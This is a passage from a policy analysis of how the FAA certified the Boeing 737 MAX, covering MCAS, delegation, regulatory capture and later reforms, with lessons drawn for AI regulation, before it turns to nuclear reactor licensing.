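Congress extended delegation in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which came too late to affect the approval of the 737 MAX. *Regulatory delegation at the FAA*, a blog post based on *New York Times* reporting, explains that the agency must now hand over responsibility for almost every aspect of a new aircraft at the outset, and can take it back only if an investigation or inspection justifies doing so. The act also created an industry-centred group to monitor the agency's performance and make recommendations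 about its employees' pay. But it strengthened oversight in some ways, by telling the FAA to have an expert panel review the ODA programme and to set up an office to improve it.

### What MCAS was for

Flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was central to both crashes. Boeing needed it because it decided in 2011 to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737. Airbus was about to sell a more fuel-efficient rival, and Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft.

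The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits close to the ground, so the new engines didn't fit where the old ones had. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was pitched steeply up. In one test manoeuvre the FAA requires, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken when it should have changed smoothly. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they didn't solve the problem.

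MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

That consistency was worth a lot of money to Boeing, which wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

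MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in ordinary flight, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

The software also became much more powerful during development. Boeing first designed it for high speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 the programme's managers approved a redesign that made it work at low speeds too, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. They did this to meet the FAA's requirements for how an aircraft behaves near a stall, when the wings lose lift.

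Boeing did not re-evaluate MCAS after the redesign or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told the committee's staff that he hadn't known when he approved the redesign that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on his engineers.

Relying on one sensor made sense only if a false activation wasn't very dangerous. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" on aviation's scale. The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, and FAA guidance allowed them four seconds.

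### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air took off from Denpasar with a newly fitted, faulty sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain didn't record in the maintenance log how they had regained control.

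The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it amid a confusing set of other warnings. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX left Addis Ababa. Soon after take-off one of its sensors began giving false readings, and MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed after six minutes, killing all 157 people on board.

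The FAA's review of the redesigned aircraft (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second. Boeing employees, including some of the company's certifiers, had raised both issues before the FAA approved the 737 MAX.

### What the FAA was not told

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of its own employees who worked on certification knew about it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. Boeing confirmed it had no record of sharing the documents and said it hadn't been required to.

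The safety case depended on pilots reacting quickly, and Boeing had evidence that a trained test pilot might not. That evidence was a single slow response, which doesn't show how most pilots would react, and the same documents give a typical reaction time of about four seconds.

Certifiers also had doubts that never reached the agency. In December 2015 one asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, an adviser to the certifiers asked what would happen if the sensor data was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up "in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser badly out of position,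 as happened on both flights.

Some certifiers asked the right questions, but they asked colleagues at Boeing, who reassured them. The committee accepts that not every failure to pass on concerns broke FAA rules. Certifiers had to decide whether the evidence met particular requirements, and had no general duty to report their concerns.

The 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing told its supplier that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which more than 80% of them lacked. A certifier agreed to put off the repair until 2020. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the faulty alert and hadn't told the FAA or the airlines about the fault. The FAA didn't consider the alert critical to safety, but the alert was part of the approved design, so every aircraft had to have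 a working one.

The most serious omission concerned the pilots' manual. On 30 March 2016, within hours of the decision to make MCAS more powerful, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the FAA group responsible for pilot training and asked to remove MCAS from the manual. An official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it. Because of the removal, most pilots did not know MCAS existed until after the first crash.

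This decision led to a criminal charge against Boeing of conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing settled in January 2021. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. In 2022, a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of fraud.

Delegation can't explain the decision about the manual, because an FAA official made it, not Boeing's certifiers. The official relied on what Boeing had told the agency, and the same thing could have happened if government employees had made every finding themselves.

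### What the FAA was told but did not grasp

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, it said that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about the system over many years, identified it by name and called it new. The committee agrees that Boeing disclosed MCAS, but objects to how Boeing described it.

The main evidence is the minutes of a 2013 meeting of Boeing employees. They worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name inside the company but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to "speed trim", an older system that also moves the stabiliser. One of Boeing's certifiers approved the plan. The minutes show that the employees chose this description partly to avoid closer scrutiny, although it was technically accurate and no senior managers attended the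 meeting.

In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and several civil aviation authorities, examined how well the FAA had understood MCAS. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the agency knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that Boeing withheld key information and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system.

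The panel's explanation, which the House committee quotes, is that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, which went to groups that weren't in touch with one another. The panel believes that if the agency's technical staff had understood the whole system, they would probably have demanded an "issue paper", a formal document that examines an unusual feature. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose. The FAA produced 88 issue papers on the 737 MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

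Boeing made MCAS more powerful in a 2016 redesign, but only one of the three parts of the FAA with some responsibility for the system knew about the change.

| FAA office | Its role | What it knew about the redesign before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Set pilot training requirements | Nothing; it let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervised Boeing's certifiers | Nothing; Boeing had not updated the certification plans |
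| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Took part in test flights | Its test pilots knew, but did not tell the other offices |

The FAA's test pilots knew the crucial fact, but the colleagues who needed it did not. Boeing was at fault for not updating its plans, but the test pilots could have told those colleagues themselves.

The FAA also gave up its last good chance to study MCAS. Two of Boeing's required safety analyses covered the system, and the FAA had at first kept the right to approve both. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated approval of it to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but also let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

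*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that there was still "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. The auditors blamed inadequate guidance on adding new technology to old aircraft, as well as gaps in communication.

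The committee emphasizes a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, while the auditors, at least in their summary, emphasize a procedure that could fail even when everyone followed it. Both explanations can be true, since a company can more easily play down a system when the regulator's procedures don't require anyone to review the whole system.

### What the FAA knew and accepted

Missing information doesn't explain some of the FAA's decisions. The agency certified the 737 MAX as a variant of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967, so Boeing didn't have to meet some newer safety rules. It also excused Boeing from installing a modern system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Such systems had been common on newly certified aircraft since 1982. Boeing argued that adding one would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA agreed. The committee thinks such a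 system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

Experts disagree about how much the first of these decisions mattered. A special committee set up by the transport secretary asked a range of specialists whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this conclusion "utterly incorrect" in a letter to the Senate. The international panel took a position in between, warning that a review limited to the changed parts may miss how a small change affects the whole aircraft and its crew.

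In other cases FAA managers overruled their own specialists. The clearest example on the 737 MAX is the rudder cable. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the fragments cut the lines that moved the control surfaces. The crash killed 112 people. FAA rules therefore require manufacturers to minimise the danger from flying engine parts, and in 1997 the agency warned Boeing that it would review the 737's controls if a later version had new engines.

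The MAX had new engines, but in 2016 FAA managers proposed to let Boeing show compliance without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to agree. The agency then convened a panel of experts, which found in January 2017 that the proposal didn't meet the minimum level of safety. A manager replied that the FAA had followed all its rules and procedures, and closed the matter. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts and four managers, had recommended against the proposal.

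Two more examples come from the Boeing 787:

- **Batteries.** An FAA engineer proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. According to a former colleague, managers didn't support this and left the decision to Boeing's certifiers, who approved the batteries without one. After two battery incidents involving fire and smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and then required a steel container.
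- **Lightning protection.** Boeing stopped fitting copper foil that protected the fuel tanks in the wings, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before getting FAA approval. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and managers reversed the decision a week later.

An FAA official told the committee's staff that Boeing had gamed the system over the foil, because it built the wings before getting approval and could then argue that a refusal would cost it millions of dollars. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with building the wings first. In his view, a manufacturer may build what it likes at its own risk, as long as it doesn't deliver anything the FAA hasn't approved.

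Neither the rudder cable nor the lightning protection had anything to do with the two crashes. Managers are also entitled to overrule their staff, and specialists can be too cautious. But the committee was troubled that so many experts had objected over the rudder cable and that managers gave no persuasive answer to their concerns.

The FAA's most consequential decision was to let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, when it could no longer claim not to know about MCAS. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency directive about the aircraft that didn't mention MCAS. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines three days later. In January 2019 Boeing was still telling the FAA that it had valid reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manuals. The agency grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada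 had done so.

### Pressure on Boeing's certifiers

The FAA had known for years that Boeing's certifiers might put the company first. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million to resolve two enforcement cases and 11 other investigations, most of them about its failure to correct or prevent known problems. The FAA had found that some employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing instead, so the settlement stated that the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA programme "will not advocate" for the company.

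In November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its certifiers about "undue pressure". Of those who responded, 39% said they had faced such pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The committee's report says in one place that certifiers "perceived potential" undue pressure and in another that they "had experienced" it. The first wording could include someone who had only seen a situation in which pressure might arise. The percentages also cover only the people who responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so. Still, more than a quarter of the respondents, who were acting for a safety regulator, feared what would happen if they spoke up. The managers in charge of the 737 MAX knew about the survey but told the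 committee's staff that undue pressure wasn't a significant problem.

The international panel also found signs of undue pressure on the certifiers, and the Department of Transportation OIG concluded that Boeing's ODA structure didn't make them independent enough. The FAA opened a formal compliance action over undue pressure in November 2018, soon after the first crash but unrelated to it. Boeing asked for three extensions before replying, and the FAA rejected its reply.

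FAA employees felt pressure from industry as well. The agency commissioned a survey of its aviation safety staff, which ran from October 2019 to February 2020. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 people surveyed replied, and the crashes had already made the subject notorious, so the figure may overstate how many staff held this view while they were certifying the MAX. 71% thought their immediate manager supported safety, which suggests they thought the problem lay higher up.

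The pressure may have continued while the FAA was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again. Senate Commerce Committee staff, who interviewed whistleblowers, concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

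## Whether the 737 MAX shows capture, and what changed afterwards

The House Transportation Committee called the FAA's poor oversight of Boeing "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". There are at least three other explanations. Boeing may have deceived an agency that would otherwise have acted, the FAA may have known too little to see the danger, or it may have been running the system Congress chose when it let manufacturers check their own aircraft.

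Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Carpenter and Moss's test of public interest, policy shift and deliberate industry action helps to separate them.

### Four explanations for the same failure

Concealment explains the approval of MCAS, the flight-control software behind both crashes, better than capture does. Boeing's employees downplayed the system to avoid closer scrutiny, and a company that had captured its regulator would have had less reason to hide anything. Certifying a dangerous aircraft was plainly against the public interest, and Boeing acted deliberately, but it is hard to find a shift in policy, because the officials applied their usual policy to a misleading description.

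Capture is a better explanation for decisions the FAA made when it knew the facts. Its managers overruled their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cable and on the 787's lightning protection, both times in Boeing's favour. Showing that Boeing's influence caused these decisions is harder, since the managers may simply have disagreed with their staff. Ali Bahrami, the FAA safety chief who defended Boeing over the 787's wings, had earlier left the agency to lobby for the aerospace industry, according to *Regulatory delegation at the FAA*. That suggests a possible motive but doesn't show that the lobbying job affected any decision.

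The FAA's lack of expertise is much older than the MAX. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009), a sociological study of how the FAA certifies aircraft, cites a 1989 review which found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification of the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its staff didn't know the system well enough to check it. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of delegated engineers for each FAA certification employee rose from about three to 11. The FAA identified 23 fields in which it needed specialists, but filled only eight posts. If this lack of expertise explains how the MAX was certified, it was capture only if manufacturers had worked to keep the agency weak.

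The FAA delegated under a power that Congress first authorised in the 1920s. The 2018 act that extended delegation came after the MAX's approval, but it is the best-documented case of industry influence in this story. According to *Regulatory delegation at the FAA*, legislators and lobbyists worked from a report on regulation that Boeing had written. The industry also helped persuade Maria Cantwell, a senator from Washington State, where Boeing builds most of its aircraft, to introduce language requiring the FAA to give up control of many parts of certification. A former FAA lawyer said the act "mandated regulatory capture".

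The 2018 act nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The act gave the industry more authority, and the industry deliberately brought this about. It is harder to show that the act went against the public interest, because a supporter could argue that handing over routine work frees the FAA's few specialists for novel designs.

The act also reduced officials' discretion over what to delegate. In this case the industry gained from a rule Congress wrote, and a regulator with more discretion might have protected the public better.

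### Judging the people instead of the aircraft

Downer doubts that any budget would let the FAA judge an aircraft for itself. An example is the test of whether a jet engine can survive hitting a bird, in which engineers run the engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The regulations specify the birds' weight, number and speed, so the test looks like a simple rule.

But somebody had to choose those numbers. The FAA uses a speed of 200 knots, although aircraft are allowed to fly at 250 knots below 10,000 feet. It argues that the slower speed makes the test harsher, because each fan blade absorbs a heavier slice of bird at the worst angle. The Air Line Pilots Association doubts this. Settling the question takes knowledge of materials, statistics and birds, and it concerns only one test of one part of the aircraft.

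The people best able to make such judgements have usually spent years working on the technology, and most of them work for manufacturers. Downer argues that the FAA therefore turns a technical problem into a social one by assessing the engineers who build and test an aircraft, because it can't fully assess the aircraft itself. Its staff learn which engineers are careful and honest, and whose warnings other engineers take seriously. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation.

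On this view, heavy reliance on a manufacturer's engineers isn't enough to show capture, since an honest and well-funded agency would rely on them too. Second-order regulation can still fail if the regulator misjudges the engineers it relies on. The FAA knew that some of Boeing's certifiers had put the company first, yet it kept delegating more of the MAX's certification to them. The ODA programme had also made their character harder to judge by reducing their contact with the agency.

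Relying on insiders can also narrow a regulator's idea of safety. Safety campaigners have long wanted smoke hoods and backward-facing seats, which could help people survive a crash, but airlines dislike the cost and the effect on customers. Downer thinks the FAA has struggled to argue for such measures because, like the industry, it defines a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash. This resembles what Kwak calls cultural capture, although no company needs to have planned it.

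An AI regulator might similarly judge a company's research staff when it can't judge their models. It would have to get to know the staff from scratch, in an industry where people change jobs often. An engineer's reputation would also be less informative if AI agents had designed the experiment, written the code and checked the result.

### How an updated aircraft kept its old alerts

The decision about the MAX's cockpit alerts best fits a theory of captured discretion. When a manufacturer significantly changes an approved aircraft, US regulations normally require the changed parts to meet current safety rules. The manufacturer can ask for an exception if the change doesn't affect the area concerned, or if compliance would be impractical or wouldn't add materially to safety. This "changed product" provision is a rule, but words such as "materially" and "impractical" leave officials a lot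 of discretion.

Boeing listed 201 significant changes between the MAX and the previous 737. In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a significant change overall, so current rules applied unless Boeing obtained exceptions. One of those rules required a modern crew-alerting system, which the MAX ended up without.

The House Transportation Committee obtained a June 2012 Boeing presentation on how to avoid this requirement. It stated that the 737's existing alerts wouldn't comply, and that complying would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk". Boeing planned to argue that compliance was impractical because the cost was out of proportion to the safety gain, and to ask finance staff "how to structure our cost story". The plan included seeking support from the company's own certifiers, who were supposed to represent the FAA. The FAA eventually accepted Boeing's argument.

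The presentation is good evidence of deliberate industry action, and the decision clearly favoured Boeing. Whether it went against the public interest is less certain. Many pilots fly more than one version of the 737, and they may make fewer mistakes if the cockpits are alike. An impartial official might have granted the exception, and nobody had said in advance how much a safety feature had to cost to count as "impractical".

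Earlier leniency probably helped. According to the presentation, success was possible "based on recent program experience", and the FAA had repeatedly exempted new versions of the 737 from current cockpit standards because the aircraft had a good record. Each exemption made the next seem more normal. The international panel that reviewed the MAX found no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety features.

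The exception may also have encouraged Boeing to conceal MCAS. AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10* describes a report to the FAA in which MITRE, a federally funded research organisation, concluded that the exception was a "critical link" in the crashes and had influenced Boeing to suppress information about MCAS. A company that has won an exception by stressing how little has changed has an obvious reason to play down a new system.

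AI companies could use a similar provision in the same way. If a law let a company update an approved model without a full review, officials would have to decide how much retraining made it a new model. A company could make a series of modest updates, each compared only with the last, and end up with a very different system from the one officials first examined.

Discretion was therefore part of the problem, but removing it would not have been enough. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulatory system was broken. It is also a warning about relying on rules. Downer reports that people in aviation widely accept that an aircraft could meet every standard and still be unsafe. A ban on letting a single sensor move the stabiliser would have stopped MCAS, but someone would have had to think of the ban before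 Boeing designed MCAS.

### The deadline that Congress lifted

After the crashes, Congress replaced the FAA's discretion over alerting with a deadline. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, gave the FAA two years to certify MAX models that were already under review and lacked modern alerts, as eNCA's *US spending bill gives Boeing reprieve on latest MAX models* explains. After that, the agency could certify them only if they met the new requirement.

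Two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, weren't ready in time. According to Shepardson (2022), *U.S. lawmakers back key Boeing 737 MAX deadline waiver*, Boeing lobbied heavily for months. In July 2022 its chief executive hinted that it might cancel the two versions. Congress lifted the deadline that December, days before it took effect.

AviationPros' *Congress Clears FAA to Certify Boeing 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 Unchanged*, a republished *Seattle Times* story, shows how much support Boeing had. Boeing's main unions backed relief for the company to protect jobs. The pilots' union at Southwest, which had ordered 234 of the MAX 7, also asked Congress to help Boeing, while the pilots' union at American Airlines wanted better alerts. The families of crash victims opposed the waiver, as did Peter DeFazio, who had led the House investigation. Congressional leaders put the waiver in a $1.7 trillion spending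 bill that members had to accept or reject as a whole.

The ban is still law, in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, but it exempts any application made before 27 December 2020. It will therefore apply to future designs but not to the aircraft that prompted it.

As a condition, Congress required Boeing to add two improvements to every MAX at its own expense. One calculates the angle of attack from other instruments, as a check on the two physical sensors, and the other lets pilots silence a false stall warning. Boeing conceded less than it appeared to, because Canadian and European regulators already intended to require both.

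The episode suggests that a bright-line rule is weakest just before it first applies to a large company, because the jobs and orders at risk are easy to count, while the public benefit lies in the future and is small for each person. An AI company with a nearly finished model could make the same argument against a ban due to start the following month.

But the clear deadline also made the retreat visible, so people could oppose Boeing's request before Congress decided. The FAA's original exception seems to have attracted little public attention until the *Seattle Times* reported on it in October 2019, after both crashes. A waiver from Congress also required a new law, whereas the exception had needed only the FAA's agreement.

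Later events make the waiver look less necessary. In December 2022, Boeing expected the FAA to certify the MAX 10 in late 2023 at the earliest. The FAA did so in October 2026 (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*). Boeing might have been able to redesign the alerts in those years, although that could have delayed certification further.

The delay also postponed the improvements, because Congress had tied their deadlines to the MAX 10's certification. From October 2027 the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate to any newly built MAX without them, and from October 2029 nobody may fly a MAX without them. If Congress had used fixed dates, the MAX 10's delay wouldn't have given the rest of the fleet more time.

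### Delegation's safety record

Delegation has also coincided with a very good safety record. Downer cites a US government study that counted 163 major accidents from 1982 to 1991 and identified the causes of 120. Only 12.5% of those 120 came from a failure of the aircraft's design or systems, while about 72% came from human error. By 1993, auditors estimated that manufacturers' engineers were doing 90 to 95% of the regulatory work.

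Part of the explanation may be that crashes are bad for business. The DC-10 had several well-publicised accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, and airlines cancelled their options to buy more. Few bought its successor, and the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually merged with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete, because a manufacturer whose future depends on a new model is also under pressure to accept more risk.

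In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer gives another reason. Tests can't reproduce everything that happens in billions of hours of flight, so manufacturers made aircraft safer by studying failures over several decades. They also kept to familiar designs and often delayed attractive innovations. Regulators of automated AI research have much less of this experience to draw on, because each generation of models differs from the last and a serious failure might not leave time to learn from it.

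European practice also suggests that delegation alone didn't cause the MAX disaster. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency approves a manufacturer's design organisation as a whole, then relies on the manufacturer's engineers to do much of the compliance checking. The agency chooses which parts of a project to examine itself. The FAA leaves much of the certification work for aircraft built abroad to the foreign regulator, so many Airbus aircraft in the United States were also certified under a system that relies on the manufacturer.

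This comparison suggests that the safety of delegation depends a good deal on how the regulator chooses, watches and protects the people it delegates to. It can't show that delegation is as safe as direct government checking, because every country with a large aircraft industry delegates.

### What the 2020 act changed

The 2020 act kept delegation but tried to make certifiers more independent. The FAA must now approve the people a company chooses for its certification unit. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots.

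Other provisions deal with the business pressures behind the MAX. A manufacturer may not offer customers rebates or other financial incentives that depend on a new aircraft's training requirements until the FAA has set those requirements. This would have ruled out the discount that Boeing promised Southwest. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's training proposals independently. Once supporting regulations are in place, assumptions about how quickly pilots react will have to be based on test data or other technical evidence.

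The rebate ban is close to a pure rule, and an inspector could check it by reading a sales contract. The protection of certifiers is more open to interpretation. The act defines interference as "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as harassment or threats, or as assigning certifiers other duties that conflict with their work. A manager who quietly gave a strict certifier a smaller pay rise might not meet that definition. The company also investigates complaints itself and reports the results to the FAA.

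The act required a panel of outside experts to review Boeing's certification unit, and the panel reported in February 2024. It found a gap between what senior managers and other employees said about the company's safety culture. It also found that Boeing had reorganised the unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But the certifiers still worked for Boeing, and managers could still retaliate against them, especially through decisions about pay and layoffs.

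### The door-plug accident and the return of Boeing's authority

In January 2024 a door plug, the panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland. Nobody died, partly because the seats next to the hole were empty.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and not put back the four bolts that held it. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing for failing to give workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It added that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed, because the agency had not made Boeing correct repeated problems with its process for removing parts.

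The door plug accident is a useful test of whether government inspectors are safer than a company's own. After the FAA certifies a design, each aircraft still needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA had taken over issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019, so its own inspectors, not Boeing's, gave final approval to the aircraft in the accident. The accident provides little evidence about the reforms to design certification, because the design was sound and the factory had failed to follow it.

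A final inspection can't easily find missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall. Ending delegation at that stage made the final approval independent of Boeing, but the useful evidence was in the factory's records of who had opened the door plug and why.

The FAA began to return Boeing's authority to certify its own jets as airworthy in September 2025. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the company and the agency alternated weeks issuing certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787. In July 2026 the FAA concluded that its findings and Boeing's were similar, and let Boeing issue all the certificates from the following week. The agency said its inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

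Having the FAA and Boeing take turns is a sensible way to compare their inspectors, as alternating examinations were for American bank regulators. However, Boeing's staff knew about the comparison and had good reason to be careful while it lasted. Agreement between the two groups also doesn't prove that either was catching the serious defects. Moving inspectors to the factory floor better addresses the problem the door plug exposed, as long as the FAA follows through.

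The FAA still had considerable power over Boeing in late 2026. After the accident it had capped MAX production at 38 a month, and had raised the limit only gradually, to 47. A production cap is an unusually effective penalty because it directly reduces sales and anyone can check compliance by counting the aircraft. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that a new 737 production line still had to pass an FAA audit before it could begin deliveries.

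Fines have been much weaker. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports a penalty for safety and production violations on the 737. Before the crashes, the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit at $12 million to $15 million per MAX, so the fine was about a quarter of the profit on one aircraft.

In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the auditors cited the door-plug accident and recent reports of shortcomings. By then, Boeing had been issuing all its own certificates for the MAX and the 787 for about four months.

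## Case-by-case licensing of nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, uses its own engineers to judge their safety, whereas the FAA leaves much of that work to the manufacturer's engineers. But the NRC's legal test is about as vague as "unacceptable risk". A reactor must provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, and Congress has never defined the phrase.

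Critics have accused the NRC both of being too lenient with the companies it regulates and of demanding so much that hardly anyone builds a reactor. Both complaints concern the same agency and the same legal standard, so the NRC's history helps show what makes regulators use their discretion leniently or strictly.

### An agency that promoted what it regulated

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission both to help a private nuclear industry get started and to protect the public from it. The commission had few detailed rules because there was almost no experience of commercial reactors to base them on. Companies proposed a design and a site, and the commission decided plant by plant what to require. It didn't finalise general design criteria until 1971, by which time it had approved dozens of reactors.

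An early case shows how the two jobs could conflict. In 1956 a group of companies asked to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's advisory committee of outside scientists said there was too little information to be sure the reactor could operate safely there. The commission granted a construction permit anyway, reasoning that the companies could answer the open questions before they applied for an operating licence.

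Labour unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the commission. Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The reactor got its operating licence, and in October 1966 some of its fuel melted, although nobody was hurt. Boeing created the same kind of momentum when it built wings without copper foil before the FAA had approved the change, and a company that had already spent a billion dollars training an AI model would create it too.

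By the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission's own specialists openly doubted the emergency cooling systems it had approved. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave the job of regulating nuclear power to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the job of promoting it to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC kept the adequate protection standard.

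### How the NRC licenses a reactor

The NRC has hundreds of pages of regulations under the general standard. Some are precise. For example, the metal tubes around the fuel must not get hotter than 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit during a loss of coolant. Others are standards themselves, such as the requirement that the parts that hold in the reactor's coolant have an "extremely low probability" of failing. The NRC normally presumes that a plant that meets the regulations provides adequate protection, but it can demand more if it thinks the regulations fall short.

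In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. It may consider cost only when it asks for safety beyond that level. Because no law defines adequate protection, when the NRC may consider cost depends on its own judgment of what is adequate.

A company can also ask for an exemption from a regulation. The NRC may grant one if it creates no undue risk and there are special circumstances, for instance if applying the regulation would not serve its purpose. New designs often need exemptions, because the NRC wrote many of its regulations for large water-cooled reactors.

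In the traditional process, a company gets a construction permit and then an operating licence, though it can now apply for both together. NRC staff check that the application is complete, then question the company, audit its calculations and write a safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, successor to the scientists who had doubts about Fermi 1, gives an independent opinion.

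People whose interests the reactor could affect can object to a lenient decision by asking for a hearing before a panel of administrative judges. This is demanding, because they have to raise specific, supported disputes and pay for their own lawyers and experts.

After a plant opens, NRC resident inspectors work there full time. The agency limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to its staff. Nearly all the NRC's money comes from the industry, through hourly charges for reviews and annual fees on licence holders.

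*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests nuclear licensing as one template for approving AI systems, with separate checks before a company trains a model and before it releases one. Anthropic's proposed remedies apply only to deployment, so they might not reach work that a check before training would cover. But Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedures may be too slow for AI.

### Davis-Besse

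In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found cracks in metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A badly cracked nozzle could shoot out and let the coolant escape. In August the NRC asked operators of similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required shutting down the reactor.

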